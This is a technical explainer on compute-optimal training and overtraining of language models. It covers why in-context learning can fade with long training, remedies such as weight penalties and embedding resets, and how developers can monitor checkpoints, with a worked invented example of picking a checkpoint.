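The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used it in 2022 to plan a model called Chinchilla. As Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, it estimates the loss of a model with N parameters after D training tokens as

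$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that remains however large the model and the data set are. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too few tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss is lowest when N and D grow at about the same rate. This led to a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters.

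The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is less certain than the rule suggests. *Skaling* (2026) compares two formulas fitted to the same runs. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond those runs, Chinchilla's formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the newer formula gives 20 to 40.

Both figures leave out the compute needed to run the model, which is about 2N operations per token. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, takes as much compute to train as Chinchilla did but only a tenth as much to run. Its loss is higher than the same training compute could have achieved, but for a developer with many users, the compute saved in running the model soon makes up for this.

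Roberts and colleagues add a newer reason to overtrain. Developers often let a model attempt a hard problem many times, and a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters solves a problem in 50 per cent of attempts, and one with 7 billion solves it in 20 per cent. Ten attempts by the small model cost as much as one by the large model and have an 89 per cent chance of including a correct answer, which helps if someone can recognise it. Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 checkpoints, none with more than 901 million parameters, and found that the best models were much smaller and trained for much longer than Chinchilla's rule implies.

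Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the ratios of 257 base models, some of them from 2026:

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The other rows cover ordinary (dense) models. For individual models, *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, released in 2025, was trained on 6 trillion tokens (about 860 per parameter) and the older Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion (about 1,900 per parameter).

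The Omniglot networks in which ICL faded had a similar ratio. A network with about 830,000 parameters that trains for 50 million steps, with 32 predictions per step, makes about 1,900 predictions per parameter. The ratio alone doesn't determine when ICL fades, because adding characters to the Omniglot data delayed the fade without changing this ratio. The similarity therefore doesn't show that Llama 3 8B has reached the point where ICL fades.

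### Where the plan assumes that abilities persist

In the loss formula, more tokens always lower the loss. A developer who chooses between training plans by predicted loss therefore assumes that extra training does not harm any ability that matters.

One version of the calculation by Roberts and colleagues makes this assumption explicit. It converts the predicted loss L on a task into average accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

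$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\theta_2}{1 + e^{\theta_1 (L - \theta_0)}}$$

With positive constants, accuracy rises whenever L falls, and L falls whenever D grows, so no choice of these constants can describe an ability that peaks halfway through training. The researchers had no reason to allow for such a peak in the eight tasks they used, which included simple science questions.

Formulas for repeated data have the same limitation. Developers who run short of good text often train on it several times, and Huang and colleagues measure the value of each repeat by how much it lowers the loss. In their 134-million-parameter models, four passes over the same data were worth 3.0 to 3.9 passes over fresh data, and the held-out loss fell throughout. They did not test whether the repeats made the models rely more on stored associations.

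The harm from extra training may appear only after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a product, as with the OLMo 3 32B checkpoints that Wen and colleagues compared. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and only about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token one.

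The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models for each length of training, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero every time. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, perplexity rose more in the models that had trained longer. Up to a point, longer training still lowered the perplexity measured after adding noise, but beyond that point it raised it. They saw no such degradation in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, though that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

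### Penalising large weights

In the Omniglot experiments, the most effective way to preserve ICL was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + c \sum_i w_i^2$$

where the wᵢ are the weights and c sets the strength of the penalty. As Singh and colleagues increased c, the decline of ICL became gentler and finally stopped, at least for as long as they trained. With c above 0.0001 the penalty was too strong, and ICL faded again.

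They concluded that ICL needs smaller weights than in-weights learning (IWL). If so, a small penalty on the weights could make training favour ICL even when IWL has the lower loss. To take invented numbers, suppose copying from the context gives a loss of 0.010 and its squared weights add up to 1,000, while stored associations give a loss of 0.001 and their squared weights add up to 2,000. Without a penalty, training favours the stored associations. With a penalty of c times the sum of squared weights, where c = 0.00001, the totals are 0.020 for copying and 0.021 for stored associations, so training favours copying.

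The penalty that preserved ICL also left the networks with little or no IWL. Accuracy on the IWL evaluator rose slightly during training and then fell, but with c above 0.0001 it never rose. This would be a problem for a language model, which has to recall facts from its weights as well as use its context.

Penalising only part of the network may be a better compromise. ICL faded less when Singh and colleagues penalised only the MLP blocks, but not when they penalised only attention. Penalising only the part of the network that processes the images also reduced the fading. A developer might therefore try a stronger penalty on the MLP blocks than on attention. However, the small network without MLP blocks lost its ICL too, so the best place for the penalty probably depends on the network's design.

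The limit of 0.0001 does not carry over to language models. Developers usually train these with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks every weight directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models trained this way did better, but only late in training. Singh and colleagues suggest that ICL may otherwise have declined at that stage, but they did not test this.

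### Resetting the embeddings

Anand and colleagues developed a method that leaves room for both strategies. It acts on the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, where a model can store facts such as "green is usually an adjective". Their method, temporary forgetting, works as follows:

1. Train the network normally for k steps. Anand and colleagues tried 100, 1,000 and 5,000 and settled on 1,000.
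2. Replace all the embeddings with new random vectors, and keep every other weight.
3. Repeat both steps until step N, which is much larger than k.
4. Stop the resets and let the embeddings train normally.

Each reset erases what the embeddings had stored about particular words, but not what the other layers have learned about using position and context. Only the use of context remains useful after each reset. The resets also train the network on random embeddings, which is what unseen tokens have. After step N, when the resets stop, the network can again store facts about common words, and it can still use context for the others.

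On the artificial sentences, a network trained this way handled unseen words almost perfectly and also memorised the common ones. If the resets never stop, the network still handles unseen words but can't keep anything in its embeddings. If they stop too early, it only sometimes keeps its ability to handle unseen words. Anand and colleagues found good values of k and N by trying many combinations, which is practical for a small network but not for a large language model.

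They also tried to restore the ability in a finished model, GPT-2 large. In each step of a short fine-tuning run, they replaced about 10 per cent of the tokens with random vectors, then restored the original embeddings. After 2,000 steps, the model was much better at drawing conclusions about an unseen token, while ordinary fine-tuning brought no such improvement. A developer who discovers late that a model has lost the ability may therefore be able to restore it with a short fine-tuning run.

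All these tests use tokens the model has never seen. When Anand and colleagues repeated the experiment on a task like the Omniglot one, ICL with familiar items lasted even without resets, so that experiment can't show whether resets would prevent the fading that Singh and colleagues saw. Nobody in these studies tried resets in the full training of a large language model.

### Changing the data

Changing the data can protect ICL without changing the training method. In Omniglot, more characters and moderately skewed frequencies delayed ICL's fading, and exact copies of the query in the context reduced or prevented it. In linear regression, removing the higher cumulants from the task pool delayed memorisation.

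For language models, the most promising change is probably to include enough text that stored associations can't predict, such as documents that define their own terms. In experiments that continued training a finished model in a new language, Basque, including some English at the start protected ICL, and so did averaging the weights.

### What each signal can detect

Developers already test models during training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how one open model's team tested its saved checkpoints with a fixed set of tests covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and simple symbolic operations. These abilities developed unevenly. Adding an ICL test to such a set takes little work.

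Tests with reassigned labels are the most direct tests of in-context learning, especially if the labels are swapped, and they take little compute. For a model with N parameters, running a test prompt takes about 2N operations per token, while training takes about 6N. If each training step uses 4 million tokens, a test with a thousand prompts of 200 tokens each uses about a sixtieth of the compute of one step.

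The test has to be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Pythia-1.4B scored at chance on a label-finding task at all six checkpoints tested, so the task could not be used to track its development. It also helps to record more than accuracy, which can miss changes in how the model responds. OLMo-2 1B never learned to find a label that occurred only once, but the share of such prompts it answered with any label at all dropped from 60 to 13 per cent between 315 billion and 839 billion training tokens.

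**The ICL score** of Olsson and colleagues takes almost no extra compute, because developers already compute the validation loss. It is good at showing when a model starts to benefit from a longer context, but bad at detecting when in-context learning fades, because the hybrid strategy also benefits from context.

**Attention patterns.** Measures of attention can show a circuit forming before the model's answers change. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) follows a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Attention to the previous token increased most clearly from step 6,500. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, two heads in the second layer became induction heads and the ICL score improved. The heads involved had begun to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream even earlier. However, the researchers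 knew which heads to examine only because they had seen the finished circuit.

Attention measures are less reliable evidence that in-context learning has faded, because heads can change function while the ability remains, as many induction heads did in Pythia. A falling induction score is therefore a reason to run a behavioural test, but it doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability.

### The local learning coefficient

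The local learning coefficient, which Carroll and colleagues used as a measure of complexity, is a more general signal, because it requires no guess about which ability might change. To define it exactly, consider all the settings of the weights near a checkpoint whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this set, and apart from a logarithmic factor

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

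The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the weight can move by √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the weight can move by the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In simple cases like these, where each weight affects the loss separately, the contributions add up, so λ behaves like a count of the weights that affect the loss.

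λ does not measure how wide the valley around a checkpoint is. The loss 100w² has a valley a tenth as wide as that of w², but λ is 1/2 for both.

To estimate λ, Hoogland and colleagues start at a checkpoint and take many small, noisy training steps, with a pull that keeps the weights close to where they started. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\bigr)$$

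The factor nβ was 21.7 for the language model, so an average increase of 2 nats gives an estimate of about 43. The theory strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a network still in training has not reached, but the estimates were stable in practice.

Their second network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression from examples in its context. They divided its training into stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing:

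| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned the best prediction without context |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned regression from the context |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It got worse on unusually large inputs |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | It continued to get worse on such inputs |
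| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | The team found no important change |

From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.12, while λ fell by 56 and the network lost some of its ability to learn from unusual examples. Each sequence had its own task, so the network was not memorising a small pool of tasks. The change was much easier to see in λ than in the loss.

But λ doesn't show which ability has changed or whether it has got worse, so someone still has to test the model. Carroll and colleagues found that regression networks had a higher λ when they had memorised more tasks, whereas here λ fell as the model lost ability.

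The method also takes a lot of computation. Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 sampling steps for each checkpoint of the small language model, and the whole run took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor. With fewer samples, they later reduced this to about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips. Badly chosen settings can make the estimates diverge or turn negative, so the settings need some calibration for each new kind of model.

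| Signal | What it detects | Value as an alarm for a fade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigned labels | Whether the model follows its context | High, especially with swapped labels | Less than one training step |
| ICL score | How much a longer context helps | Low | Almost none |
| Attention patterns | Whether particular heads match and copy | Sometimes early, but prone to false alarms | Little computation, but expert work |
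| Local learning coefficient | Large changes of any kind | Indirect | Thousands of sampling steps per checkpoint |

A sensible routine is to run the test with reassigned labels on every saved checkpoint and use the more demanding measures only to investigate a decline in the test score.

### An invented run with five checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a model on 5 trillion tokens and saves a checkpoint after each trillion. The ICL test has 1,000 questions with reassigned labels. Each question has two possible labels, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The knowledge test has no examples in the prompt.

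| Checkpoint | Training loss | ICL test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 52% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.20 | 58% | 48% |
| 3 | 2.14 | 64% | 53% |
| 4 | 2.10 | 62% | 56% |
| 5 | 2.07 | 57% | 58% |

The developer first has to decide whether the decline after checkpoint 3 is real. With n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

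or about 1.5 percentage points at 60 per cent. For the difference between two checkpoints tested on separate questions, it is about 2.2 points. The drop from 64 to 62 per cent is therefore well within chance. The drop from 64 to 57 per cent is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of a difference falls to about 0.7 points, and even the smaller drop would stand out.

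Using more questions doesn't protect against swings in the model itself. Wen and colleagues saw one ability collapse completely and return within 40 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues found that the influence of the requested property on OLMo-2 7B's answer varied between 2.9 and 5.3 nats across checkpoints after the first trillion tokens. The developer should therefore also test a few checkpoints just before and after checkpoints 3 and 5. If the scores around checkpoint 5 are all close to 57 per cent, the decline has probably lasted.

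The right checkpoint then depends on how people will use the model. If users will define their own categories in the prompt, checkpoint 3 is best. If they will mostly ask factual questions without supplying any documents, checkpoint 5 is better. For mixed use, the developer can combine the two tests:

$$\text{score} = w \times \text{ICL} + (1-w) \times \text{knowledge}$$

where w is the importance of ICL. Checkpoint 3 has the highest score if w is above 0.6, checkpoint 4 if w is between about 0.29 and 0.6, and checkpoint 5 if it is lower. With w = 0.5, the scores are 58.5, 59.0 and 57.5. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are then too close to separate, and the developer can let some other consideration decide, such as safety tests.

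If the model will be fine-tuned, these scores are not enough, because a better base model can perform worse after fine-tuning. The developer should give checkpoints 3, 4 and 5 the same short fine-tuning and compare the results.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually not ready for use, because developers lower the learning rate towards the end to reduce the loss further. They can run this final phase separately from each promising checkpoint. Huang and colleagues trained their models at a constant learning rate, then branched off runs of different lengths and lowered the rate over the last 20 per cent of each. In seven comparisons, the branches' losses came within 0.0012 nats of those of separately tuned runs. Developers need to repeat the ICL test after this phase, because a lower learning rate brought some of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks closer to memorising.

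None of this is possible if the developer kept only the last checkpoint. At two bytes per weight, 100 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. Resuming training also requires the optimiser's internal state, which is several times larger than the weights.

### Tuning to the test

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and each takes a separate test of 1,000 questions. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 63 per cent on average, by chance alone. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions corrects for this. This is easy with reassigned labels, since a short program can generate as many questions as needed.

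It is harder to avoid shaping the whole training process around one test. Perez and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, pointed out that developers often choose training settings partly by testing models on tasks that require ICL. This may have protected ICL in language models, but it also makes a good score on those tasks weaker evidence of how well a model will do on others. For example, the gains that Yang and colleagues got from a few added documents may not extend beyond tests in the same format. Developers should therefore keep at least one test out of all decisions about data and settings until the end.

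### Giving up knowledge

In the invented run, choosing checkpoint 3 over checkpoint 5 gains 7 points on the ICL test but loses 5 points on the knowledge test. Users can make up for some of the missing knowledge by putting documents in the prompt, and a model with strong ICL should use them well. But this makes every request longer and more expensive, and it doesn't work when nobody knows which document to supply.

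Before training starts, a developer who expects the decline could instead choose a larger model and train it on fewer tokens. Training 11.7 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training 7 billion on 5 trillion. The larger model can store more knowledge and is trained on each fact fewer times, but it takes two-thirds more compute to run. Its ICL might also peak at a different point, so it needs the same tests.

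### Relying on small models

The clearest cases of fading come from small networks on artificial tasks, which is the strongest reason not to shorten a training run. In language models, more training has often helped. For example, OLMo-2 7B began to combine the invented word endings correctly only after training on more than a trillion tokens.

Small experiments therefore justify testing for a fade, but not stopping early before one appears. Remedies such as stronger penalties and embedding resets call for the same caution, because they could harm a large model in ways that small networks don't reveal, and a failed run is expensive. A pilot run with a smaller model on the same data can catch some of these problems. It is less useful for predicting when ICL will fade, because that depends on how often the same associations recur during training, and a short pilot repeats them far less often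 than the full run.
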